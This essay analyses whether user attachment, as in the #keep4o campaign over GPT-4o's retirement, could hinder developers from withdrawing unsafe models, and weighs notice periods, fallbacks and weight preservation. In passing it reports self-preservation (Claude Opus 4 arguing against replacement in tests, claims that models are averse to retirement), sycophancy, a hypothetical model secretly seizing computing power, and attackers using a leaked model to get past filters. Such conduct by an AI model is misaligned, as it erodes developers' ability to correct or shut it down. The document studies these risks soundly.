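When OpenAI gave way in August 2025, it had not claimed that GPT-4o was dangerous. Some researchers fear that users could put the same pressure on a developer that had found a real danger. The argument runs in four steps:

1. A developer promises to pull a model if a stated danger sign appears.
2. Pulling a popular model costs the developer money and trust, and hurts some of the people who use it.
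3. In August 2025, costs of this kind led OpenAI to reverse a removal within about a day.
4. Similar costs could therefore delay, weaken or undo a withdrawal made for safety.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's current policies are vague about recalling a released model, and a developer can respond to a danger without withdrawing the model. *Deployment corrections*, a 2023 proposal by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams, sorts the possible responses into five groups: blocking particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, disabling some of its abilities, prohibiting high-risk uses, and shutting it down. A developer under pressure from users could choose one of the milder responses and say, perhaps correctly, that it had followed its policy.

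Backlash can also affect a developer's decisions before any danger sign appears. O'Brien, Ee and Williams warn that companies with reasons not to restrict their models may set "too high a bar" for doing so, or fail to build the tools they would need. A company wary of repeating August 2025 might define its danger sign so narrowly that it almost never had to act. Public reversals are likely to understate users' influence because they don't include cases where the company never withdrew the model.

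### Which pressures are documented?

O'Brien, Ee and Williams predicted that pulling models would get harder as more people adopted them and used them for more sensitive purposes. In their two examples of easy withdrawals, Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic messages, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model that made things up, after three days. Neither had been available long enough for much to depend on it. GPT-4o had been available for 15 months by August 2025, and Lai found that people relied on it both as a tool and as a companion.

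Some users announced in August 2025 that they were cancelling their subscriptions. In its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), dated 10 February, the #keep4o movement threatened a "Global Cancellation Strike" unless OpenAI restored the old models, released their weights and admitted deceiving users by the end of 12 February. OpenAI went ahead with the final retirement on 13 February. Nobody has published a count of cancellations from either protest, so we can only infer how much money OpenAI lost or feared losing.

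Damage to OpenAI's reputation among its most committed users is easier to show. According to Platformer, a Reddit post accusing the company of "the biggest bait-and-switch in AI history" received 10,000 upvotes. In Wu's eight months of posts, the most common topic was how OpenAI had handled the controversy and whether users could still trust it. Of the posts clear enough to classify, 15.3 percent were mainly about this and 14.9 percent were mainly about people's experiences with GPT-4o itself. How far the distrust spread beyond the campaign is unknown. Concern for reputation can also lead a developer to withdraw a model, as it did in April 2025, when screenshots of ChatGPT's flattery were embarrassing OpenAI.

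OpenAI considered users' distress, at least in how it handled the final retirement. It told the Wall Street Journal, in the report carried by To Vima, that it had consulted its advisory council on well-being about how to support people attached to its models. No published evidence shows that users' distress changed the retirement date. It is also unknown whether losing GPT-4o did lasting harm.

O'Brien, Ee and Williams note that shutting down a model could lead to deaths in certain industries. A developer that hesitated to cut off an ambulance dispatcher that relied on the model would be weighing one safety risk against another rather than giving in to complaints.

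Many campaigners said that nothing else could replace GPT-4o. Wu documented this complaint, but its accuracy is harder to establish. Keeman and Keeman found similar empathy scores in newer models, though these were not the models users were comparing. Scientists can also lack a substitute, but for a different reason. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points out that shutting down a model conflicts with the stability researchers need to reproduce earlier results.

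Competition has the least direct evidence in GPT-4o's case. O'Brien, Ee and Williams worry that a cautious company would lose customers to less cautious rivals, and that freely available models might soon match whatever it had withdrawn, making the withdrawal less effective. OpenAI had strong competitors, but few Keep4o posts were mainly about alternatives.

The lack of a substitute and competition from rivals also partly offset each other. Customers have less reason to leave if no other model will do, and they lose less from a withdrawal if a rival's model is just as good. A developer with many kinds of customer could still face both pressures at once, because a business that uses a model to summarise documents can change supplier fairly easily, while someone attached to a companion can't.

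### How much money was at stake?

The 0.1 percent of users who still chose GPT-4o each day in January 2026 were at most about 800,000 people. If all of them had cancelled $20-a-month plans, OpenAI would have lost $16 million a month, or $192 million a year. Altman had said in November 2025 that he expected the company to finish the year with annualised revenue above $20 billion. The loss would have been just under 1 percent of that.

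The actual loss would probably have been lower. The number of daily users may have been much smaller than 800,000, some would have stayed, and OpenAI would have saved the computing it spent on those who left. The loss could have been higher mainly because some of these users may have been on the $200 Pro plan. If one in ten had been (an invented share), the loss would have been $30.4 million a month, still less than 2 percent of revenue.

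The #keep4o movement calls the 0.1 percent figure "statistical gaslighting" because OpenAI divided by a total that included hundreds of millions of free users who couldn't choose GPT-4o. The objection is fair if the percentage is meant to measure the model's popularity among people who could choose it. But it doesn't affect the estimate of lost revenue, which depends on the number of people who might cancel, not their share of all users.

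OpenAI's growth had also made a loss of this size easier to bear. Wu cites estimates by Appfigures, a company that tracks app sales, that ChatGPT's mobile apps brought in $20.3 million in May 2024 after app-store fees. A loss of $16 million a month would have wiped out most of that, but by early 2026 it would have been a small fraction of the company's revenue.

OpenAI had much more to lose in August 2025. GPT-4o was then the default for a service with 700 million weekly users, and anyone who disliked the change might have cancelled, including people who had never thought about which model they used. Before GPT-5, few Plus subscribers used a reasoning model on a given day, so most of the others who opened ChatGPT were probably using GPT-4o. If there were 15 million Plus subscribers (another invented number) and one in ten left, OpenAI would have lost $30 million a month.

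OpenAI also had reason to associate GPT-4o with growth. According to To Vima, people involved in training the model told the Journal that staff credited it with helping to produce big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025. Appfigures estimated that ChatGPT's mobile revenue rose 22 percent on the day OpenAI announced GPT-4o. Publicity and new features may have contributed more to that rise than the model's personality did, but an executive deciding whether to remove the model in August could not easily have separated their effects.

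Reinstating GPT-4o gave OpenAI time to learn who wanted it, and by January 2026 the company had months of data on which users had switched back. A developer that discovered a serious danger in its current default model would have no such data, so its position would be closer to OpenAI's in August 2025 than in February 2026.

### Would a withdrawal for safety go differently?

OpenAI presented the August removal as a way to simplify ChatGPT, so the backlash is only indirect evidence of what would happen in an emergency. If the company had announced that GPT-4o was dangerous, some users would probably have accepted the loss. Platformer argued that people deserved months of notice, but made an exception for catastrophic harm. Announcing a danger would also have made it harder for OpenAI to give in to users who still objected.

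The routing of September 2025 is a partial test, because OpenAI presented it as a safety measure and subscribers were still furious. In Wu's data, 39 percent of the posts opposing interventions of this kind argued that there was no equal alternative to GPT-4o, and 30 percent defended its style or the quality of its answers. Many users were therefore judging a safety measure by how it affected their conversations. The #keep4o movement also accused OpenAI of using safety "as a psychological shield". But OpenAI kept the routing. Giving a safety reason doesn't seem to have calmed people much, though it may have made the company less willing to back down.

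Keeman and Keeman report that Character.ai, a service where people talk to invented characters, went further and banned all users under 18 in October 2025, after lawsuits alleging that conversations with its chatbots had contributed to teenagers' suicides. Teenagers can become as attached to a companion as adults can, but the company also had to worry about courts and parents. Users' wishes carry less weight when someone else can punish a company for keeping a product available. They carried even less when the US government forced Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5.

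OpenAI could easily reinstate GPT-4o because it was still running the model for other customers. A developer that has just withdrawn a dangerous model could restore it almost as easily, since it will usually still have the weights and the chips that ran it. Legal risk would be a greater deterrent than technical difficulty. OpenAI could describe the August reversal as listening to customers, but a developer that restored a model it had just declared dangerous would give any future plaintiff powerful evidence.

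The harm from GPT-4o was also disputed, and it fell on a minority of users. A developer might resist pressure more firmly if its model could help someone build a weapon, but the first evidence of a catastrophic danger may be disputed too. O'Brien, Ee and Williams describe such risks as complex and highly uncertain, and expect disagreement over which capabilities count as dangerous. An executive who is only 60 percent sure a model is dangerous will be easier to talk out of withdrawing it than one who has seen clear proof.

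GPT-4o mainly endangered its own users, but if a model helped someone release a pathogen, most of the victims would be people who didn't use it. The model's users would bear all of the loss if it were withdrawn but only a small part of the danger if it stayed, so they might have less reason to accept a withdrawal than GPT-4o's users did.

OpenAI's own statements suggest that the August dispute was more than an ordinary product dispute. The company had already admitted that its April update was sycophantic and, in a post that Willison quoted, that GPT-4o sometimes missed signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It still restored the model within days of the second admission. OpenAI later listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements, as Wu notes, and on 28 October Altman said that GPT-4o was harming some users. The company kept it in ChatGPT for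 another 108 days, until six months after the reinstatement.

OpenAI did limit access during those months. It never gave free users the model back, and it rerouted some sensitive conversations. In *kaiwilliams s shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, kaiwilliams listed the four steps a Plus subscriber had to take to reach GPT-4o, from the settings to a submenu, and suspected that OpenAI had designed the process to put people off. These limits probably protected some vulnerable people, but OpenAI hasn't published figures showing how many.

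The record suggests that user backlash can delay a model's retirement, but does not show that it can stop a developer from withdrawing a model for safety reasons. Protest led OpenAI to restore GPT-4o despite a fault the company had already admitted, but OpenAI still retired the model later. Restoring it did not breach any OpenAI safety threshold, because the company had none for this kind of harm.

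### Can a model gain defenders against its own withdrawal?

Naito argues that attachment narrows the "governance window", the period in which a company or regulator can still change or withdraw a system effectively. Few people mind changes to a model they have just started using. Once attached, they may experience even a safety update as losing someone close, which makes the update politically or commercially damaging. Naito expects that companies may respond by keeping old models longer than is technically sensible, and notes that this is risky when those models have known safety faults.

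Naito compares the GPT-4o backlash with three other cases. When developers added safety filters to Stable Diffusion, an image generator, users mainly complained about creative restrictions and worse performance. When OpenAI moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, users complained about accuracy and cost. Only the changes to Replika and GPT-4o provoked something like grief. Naito concludes that backlash is worse when people are more attached and when the change is harder to reverse.

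Four selected cases can suggest that pattern but can't establish it. Naito's data are 150 posts from the first two days, which record what people felt but don't measure what companies or regulators could still do. Later events also don't fit the idea that removing a model simply gets harder with time. OpenAI failed to remove GPT-4o after 15 months but succeeded after 21, despite more posts under the Keep4o hashtag. By then it had moved most people to other models, so the number of attached users may matter more than how long they have been attached.

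A model can gain defenders in this way without having a goal of staying in service, and no published evidence shows that GPT-4o had one. OpenAI trained updates to GPT-4o on users' choices between answers, and those choices favoured warmth and agreement. Those traits helped some people grow fond of the model, and some of them fought to keep it. An AI system that deliberately recruited people to prevent its shutdown would be much more alarming, but the developer's immediate problem would be similar, because in both cases people would be demanding the model back.

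Sycophancy could strengthen user backlash. If a user asks a flattering model whether its developer is wrong to retire it, the model may well say yes and then help write a petition. A developer can also use the model's influence for its own purposes. The #keep4o movement claims that after announcing the retirement, OpenAI instructed GPT-4o to present the move to a newer model as "positive, safe, and beneficial".

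Some people treat the attachment itself as a safety problem. Keeman and Keeman cite a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional connection can influence people so strongly that they oppose its withdrawal. The OpenAI employee known as roon called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model". An aligned model reliably behaves as its developers intend and in people's interests. In the post, roon did not explain how GPT-4o fell short. Wu confirmed roon's employment at OpenAI from a July 2026 public statement whose signatories had to prove where they worked.

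If developers retire the models nobody defends and keep the ones people love, then over several generations the models still in service could increasingly be those that inspire attachment, even if nobody planned it.

OpenAI's record gives only weak support to the idea that user backlash could stop a developer from pulling an unsafe model. In August 2025, OpenAI restored GPT-4.1 and o4-mini to Plus subscribers along with GPT-4o, though users hadn't campaigned for those two on a comparable scale. It then retired all three on the same day in February 2026. Affection for GPT-4o may have kept all three available for six more months, but it didn't keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT any longer than the other two.

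The worry is most serious when a model's appeal and its danger come from the same trait. The Journal's report, carried by To Vima, traced both GPT-4o's popularity and its potential for harm to the way it formed emotional connections by mirroring and encouraging people. Strengthening that trait could win the model more defenders and put more people at risk. The ability to help design a pathogen wouldn't make a model more lovable in the same way, but a popular model could still have that ability, and its users would be defending it for unrelated reasons.

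Supporters of the #keep4o movement reply that this line of argument treats a reasonable preference as a symptom. They say that GPT-4o supported neurodivergent people in a world they often find inaccessible, and that calling this addiction or delusion is insulting and dangerous. They also accuse OpenAI of encouraging the attachment it later criticised. When the company launched GPT-4o with a demonstration of a warm, conversational assistant, Altman posted the word "her", the title of a film about a man who falls in love with an AI.

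The campaign supports its reply with its own survey of 604 people. In it, 75 percent of users said GPT-4o had increased their contact with other people, and 1 percent said their social lives had got worse. Among those who used it for accessibility, 47 percent said their therapists viewed this positively. People who already valued the model were the most likely to answer such a survey, and the therapists' opinions are second-hand, so these percentages can't show how GPT-4o affected its users in general.

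The reply is reasonable even without the survey. People have an ordinary reason to object when a model that helps them write or get through a bad night is replaced by one that doesn't. People have also mourned models that had no scandal over flattery like GPT-4o's. Platformer reports that about 200 people attended a funeral in San Francisco for Anthropic's Claude 3 models on 2 August 2025, days before GPT-4o's removal. Treating every protest as proof that a model manipulated its users would also make it impossible to count any protest as evidence that the model helped them.

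Even reasonable users can make it harder for a developer to withdraw an unsafe model. The developer loses the same revenue whether the subscribers who leave were deluded about the model or well served by it. If losing the model does hurt them, the developer has to weigh that harm against the danger and convince them that the danger is greater.

Some of OpenAI's staff may have made it harder to pull an unsafe model. According to the #keep4o movement, one employee advertised a "funeral" party for GPT-4o on its last day, and roon joked about how fun it was to provoke the campaign. People who have watched a company's staff mock them are less likely to believe the company when it says a model they rely on is dangerous.

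## What would make a widely used model easier to withdraw?

People cope better with losing a model if they have time to adjust. A developer can give them that time in a planned retirement but not in an emergency. Researchers who studied the GPT-4o protest have mostly proposed measures for retirements planned months ahead. A developer that has to end access within hours can use only what it has already prepared, such as another model to move people to or a filter for dangerous requests. Nobody has tested any of these measures in an experiment on a model retirement, so the evidence for them comes from protest posts, research on other technologies and a few precedents.

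### Softening a planned retirement

Advance notice gives people time to look for a replacement while the old model still works, and to say goodbye to a companion. One user in Lai's sample wrote to "Hugh", a companion on GPT-4o, "I wish I got a chance to say goodbye." Naito recommends clearly signposted retirement schedules. According to research on software interfaces cited by Wu, a provider should mark a feature as outdated before removing it and tell developers what to use instead.

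Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets out such a policy for API customers, who get at least 60 days' notice and a recommended replacement for each model. Claude Opus 3 got 189 days, but the five notices Anthropic has issued since December 2025 have stayed close to the minimum, at 60 to 62 days. OpenAI promises about three times as much notice for its generally available models but doesn't always give it.

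Naito also proposes a short period in which everyone can use the old and new models side by side, so that users can transfer their attachment to the new one. Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations*, a help page for users, recommends that they start such comparisons as soon as the company announces a retirement, using the kinds of conversation that matter most to them. OpenAI offers organisations something similar. According to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, administrators can turn on some older models for "a limited transition period". The same page lists GPT-4o both as retired and as available, which makes it harder to plan a move.

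An overlap between old and new models doesn't persuade everyone to switch. Paying ChatGPT users had three months to compare GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.2, and some still planned to cancel their subscriptions together on the day GPT-5.1 was withdrawn. Overlaps also cost money. Anthropic has pointed out that the cost of offering models rises roughly in proportion to their number. A developer that releases a model every two months and keeps each for a year runs six at a time. Keeping each for another six months would mean running nine, which would cost about 50% more.

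Opt-in switching leaves people on the old model until they choose to move. Lai cites earlier studies in which opt-in changes with clear settings helped people adapt and reduced reactance, though those studies weren't about losing an AI companion. People who never opt in still lose the model when it is retired, but opt-in switching can reduce their number beforehand. OpenAI's withdrawals have gone more smoothly when few people were still using the product.

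Adjustable tone is for people who mainly miss how a model talked. OpenAI added settings for warmth and enthusiasm before it retired GPT-4o. Anthropic suggests that users who can't describe what they miss ask Claude to review their favourite conversations and write instructions for itself. Users may recreate the old model's faults along with the qualities they liked, so a developer that retires a model for flattering people has to limit how flattering the settings can make the next one.

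Users can also carry their history to the new model. Lai proposes archives, optional access to old models, and ways to take parts of a relationship from one model to another. The proposal builds on the work of Banks, who studied the closure of Soulmate and called for "designing for exit". Carrying memories over would suit people who think a companion can exist outside one app, as some Soulmate users did. But someone who believes that Hugh exists only in GPT-4o may see a new model with Hugh's memories as an impostor. Anthropic lets new models search a user's past chats, but concedes that its suggestions "can only go so far".

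Wu lists similar arrangements and notes that evidence on whether they work is limited. A company could test them the next time it routinely retires a model. It could randomly give some users 30 days with both models and others 90 days, or switch some users automatically and let others choose, and then compare complaints, cancellations and well-being.

### The conflict between notice and speed

Giving notice before withdrawing an unsafe model leaves more time for it to do harm. If the danger is that people misuse the model, they can also see from a published shutdown date how long they have left. The measures that make a retirement feel fair can therefore make an emergency worse, unless the developer has done the time-consuming preparation in advance.

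| Measure | With months to spare | Within hours |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | People can say goodbye, test replacements and rewrite software | Impossible, though the developer can publish in advance what would lead it to pull a model |
| Old and new models side by side | People can compare them and get used to the new one | Impossible, but easier on users who already know another model |
| Opt-in switching | Fewer people are left at the end | Impossible |
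| Adjustable tone | People can make the new model more familiar | Works if the replacement already has the settings |
| Memory and history | People don't have to start again | Works if the replacement can already read them |

The last two rows suggest that developers should always offer tone settings and portable memories instead of introducing them just before they retire a model. People who regularly move their history between models would also find a sudden move less strange.

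A developer can sometimes withdraw a model in two stages, blocking the dangerous use immediately and retiring the rest of the model with proper notice. This works better when the danger can be separated from what people like about the model. Few users would notice if a chatbot stopped answering questions about designing pathogens. With GPT-4o, the risky conversations were often the emotional ones that its most attached users valued, so subscribers were furious when OpenAI sent some of those conversations to another model.

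### What could work within hours

Cutting off access is the easy part of withdrawing a model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. Seven hours later, Moon (2026) reported in *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that nobody could use either model. All of Anthropic's other models kept running, so customers could switch to those.

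*Deployment corrections* recommends arranging fallbacks before they are needed, especially for customers whose work affects people's safety. A fallback could be an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff. An earlier model is the most convenient, but it may have the same fault. OpenAI partly ran into this problem in April 2025, when it replaced a sycophantic update with a March version that was also sycophantic. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a company discovers that its model has been secretly taking over computing power and refuses to bring back any earlier model until it knows whether that one could do the same. A developer can avoid having to make this check during a crisis by testing its fallback for known dangers beforehand.

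The developer could also keep serving an approved list of essential customers, such as emergency services, and cut off everyone else. This fails if attackers can get into the approved accounts. *Deployment corrections* describes another scenario in which a company considers such a list but shuts the model down completely because it decides that its customers' accounts could be hacked.

Restricting only the dangerous use is less disruptive. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new filter that blocks the technique behind the government's order in over 99 percent of cases. If one attempt in a hundred got through and each attempt was independent, someone who tried a hundred times would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The developer therefore also has to detect repeated attempts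 and block the account.

Filters also annoy people who are doing nothing wrong. *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale* (Schenck, 2026) explains that Fable 5 was already a locked-down version of Mythos 5. Anthropic said many users had complained that Fable 5's safeguards were too broad. Still, a user who loses a few legitimate answers has less reason to protest than one who loses the whole model.

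Conditions for withdrawing a model are more useful if the developer sets them before a backlash begins. *Deployment corrections* gives the example of a company finding clear evidence that someone has used its model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The company would then call an emergency meeting, keep the model only for safety-critical customers, and move everyone else to the previous generation until it had fixed the problem. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), which builds on the same proposal, adds that developers need continuous logging and monitoring to detect when such thresholds have been crossed.

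Anthropic's and OpenAI's current safety frameworks are much less specific about recalling a released model. Anthropic's 60-day promise, unlike OpenAI's notice policy, has no stated exception for safety, but the company could presumably suspend a model first and retire it later, as it did in effect when it temporarily suspended Fable 5. Publishing the conditions for a recall would also give users a kind of advance notice, because they would know what could lead to a model's withdrawal, even if they didn't know when it would happen.

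Someone also needs the authority to act. In the scenario about stolen computing power, the head of the security team shuts the model down at about five in the morning while the chief executive is asleep, as the company's plan allows. O'Brien, Ee and Williams compare this shared authority to the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop the line. They also recommend training staff on the most likely and most damaging events, and on problems nobody has identified yet. Too many false alarms would lead staff to ignore warnings and users to doubt the next withdrawal.

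A rehearsal could include customers too. A developer could warn everyone, then move them to the fallback model for an hour to find out whose software breaks and whether the fallback can handle the traffic. The developer would learn less about grief, because people would know their usual model was coming back.

The decision to restore a model may matter even more than the decision to withdraw it. In August 2025, Altman was able to promise GPT-4o's return within about a day of its removal. *Deployment corrections* proposes "an extremely high bar" for bringing back a model capable of catastrophe, and lists a ban on redeployment until independent reviewers approve it. The paper describes a similar process in COVID-19 vaccine trials. When a participant fell ill and a company paused its trial, an independent safety board investigated and recommended whether to restart, and regulators reviewed the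 recommendation. If an executive can't restore a model alone, subscribers have less reason to press for its return and the executive has less reason to give in. Requiring independent approval would be excessive for a planned retirement, since a company should be free to admit that it misjudged what customers wanted.

Contracts can create similar pressure to restore a model, so O'Brien, Ee and Williams also recommend exceptions to uptime guarantees and clear rules on refunds. Refunds would do little for Keep4o campaigners, since hardly any of them asked for compensation.

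The paper's plan for notifying customers shows how little emergency planning has considered users' attachment to models. Under the plan, the developer first tells safety-critical customers, including companies that build mental health apps, while a public announcement, an email and a website update may be enough for individual subscribers. Yet someone who talks to a general chatbot every night about suicidal thoughts may need as much help as the user of a mental health app. A developer could prepare by writing the message in advance, listing crisis services by country, giving people a copy of their conversations, and testing how the fallback model responds to someone grieving for the old one.

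### Testing for emotional reliance before release

Fewer users would become attached to a model if its developer spotted that it encouraged emotional reliance before releasing it. OpenAI now tests for this reliance in long simulated conversations, but it has not published a score at which a model would fail.

These tests evaluate what the model writes. They can detect a chatbot encouraging a lonely person to avoid their friends, but they can't measure attachment because their users are simulated. A model could pass every test and still be hard to withdraw because people like it. To measure attachment, a developer would have to study real people over time, as OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab did for 28 days with GPT-4o. They published the results ten months after the model's launch.

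It isn't clear how long such a trial should last. Wu cites a 12-week study of 25 users of the companion app Replika, in which relationships with the app generally developed gradually, while Banks found that deep attachment can form quickly. A trial of a few weeks would detect some attachment but miss what forms more slowly. Twelve weeks is about half the time GPT-5.5 spent in ChatGPT, so a company that replaces its models this quickly is unlikely to wait that long.

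Naito proposes continuing to measure attachment after a model's release, separately for different groups of users. The measures would be sustained daily use, returns to a model after the developer has announced its retirement, and voluntary surveys about how much people would miss it. None of these requires reading anyone's conversations. Naito hopes to predict when attachment will make a change politically or psychologically impossible, but doesn't say what level of use would mark that point. Heavy use alone can't show that this point has been reached, since a programmer who uses a model all day may be happy to replace it.

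Developers could also limit the features that encourage attachment. Lai lists human-sounding names and voices, small talk and a stable personality. *Deployment corrections* includes two restrictions meant to limit what a model can do: ending a session after a set number of messages, and reducing how much earlier text the model can take into account. Both would also interrupt a user's relationship with the model, but they would make the product worse for people writing novels or long programs.

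It is also hard to know which features to limit. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, for the same amount of use, people who used voice reported less dependence than those who typed. Memory helps a chatbot become a confidant, but it also lets the next model continue where the last one stopped. A developer that ties memory to the service rather than to a particular model may make any one model easier to retire, but also make it harder for customers to leave the company.

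### Keeping the weights without publishing them

In November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of models it uses heavily itself, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and record its preferences, without committing to act on them. In a pilot, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its own retirement but asked for more support for users who had come to value a particular model. Anthropic then published a help page on adapting to new models.

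Some of Anthropic's reasons concern the models themselves. In fictional tests, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced and, when it had no other option, resorted to what Anthropic called "concerning misaligned behaviors". The company hopes models will resist less if retirement doesn't mean deletion. It also thinks models might have interests that matter morally, though it calls this its most speculative reason.

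The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, praised the commitments as going beyond anything at other labs, but wanted practical ways for people to keep using old models. Anthropic has since provided this for one model, Claude Opus 3. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying subscribers, and to API customers on request. It also gave the model a newsletter for weekly essays. Anthropic chose Opus 3 partly because many users loved it, and has not promised to do the same for other models.

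Paying subscribers who love Opus 3 have lost very little. Keeping most access in place is a good way to avoid a backlash over a model that is merely old, but it doesn't help with an unsafe one. It also rewards users for their attachment, which could encourage users of the next popular model to campaign for the same treatment.

Others think Anthropic hasn't gone far enough. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Fiora Starlight, 2026) argues that many models, especially older Claude models, are strongly averse to being retired, and that retiring them anyway damages the relationship between models and their developers. Newer models object less, which Starlight suspects is an unhealthy adaptation to how developers treat them. Starlight wrote the essay for the research group Anima Labs, whose founders had not reviewed it. A model's statements about its own retirement are uncertain evidence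 of what, if anything, it wants, and Anthropic warns that the setting of an interview can bias the answers.

Stored weights should make it easier to withdraw a model on incomplete evidence, because the developer can restore it if the concern turns out to be unfounded. They also give users a reason to campaign, because users know the model could return. A few models may be too dangerous to keep. *Deployment corrections* lists destroying a model among its most extreme options, because deleted weights can't be stolen. Anthropic's promise to preserve every public model has no stated exception for such models.

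Publishing a model's weights makes it harder to withdraw, though some Keep4o supporters present it as another form of preservation. A company can filter requests, ban users or switch a model off only while every message passes through a system it controls. After publishing the weights, it can delete its download page and change the licence for future users, but it can't find or erase the copies people have already downloaded. Those people can also remove the safeguards by training the model further.

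A published model can also weaken safeguards elsewhere. In the *Deployment corrections* scenario that ends in a complete shutdown, attackers use a leaked model to work out how to get past the filters on a stronger one. Even if the owner takes the stronger model offline, nobody can recall the leaked one.
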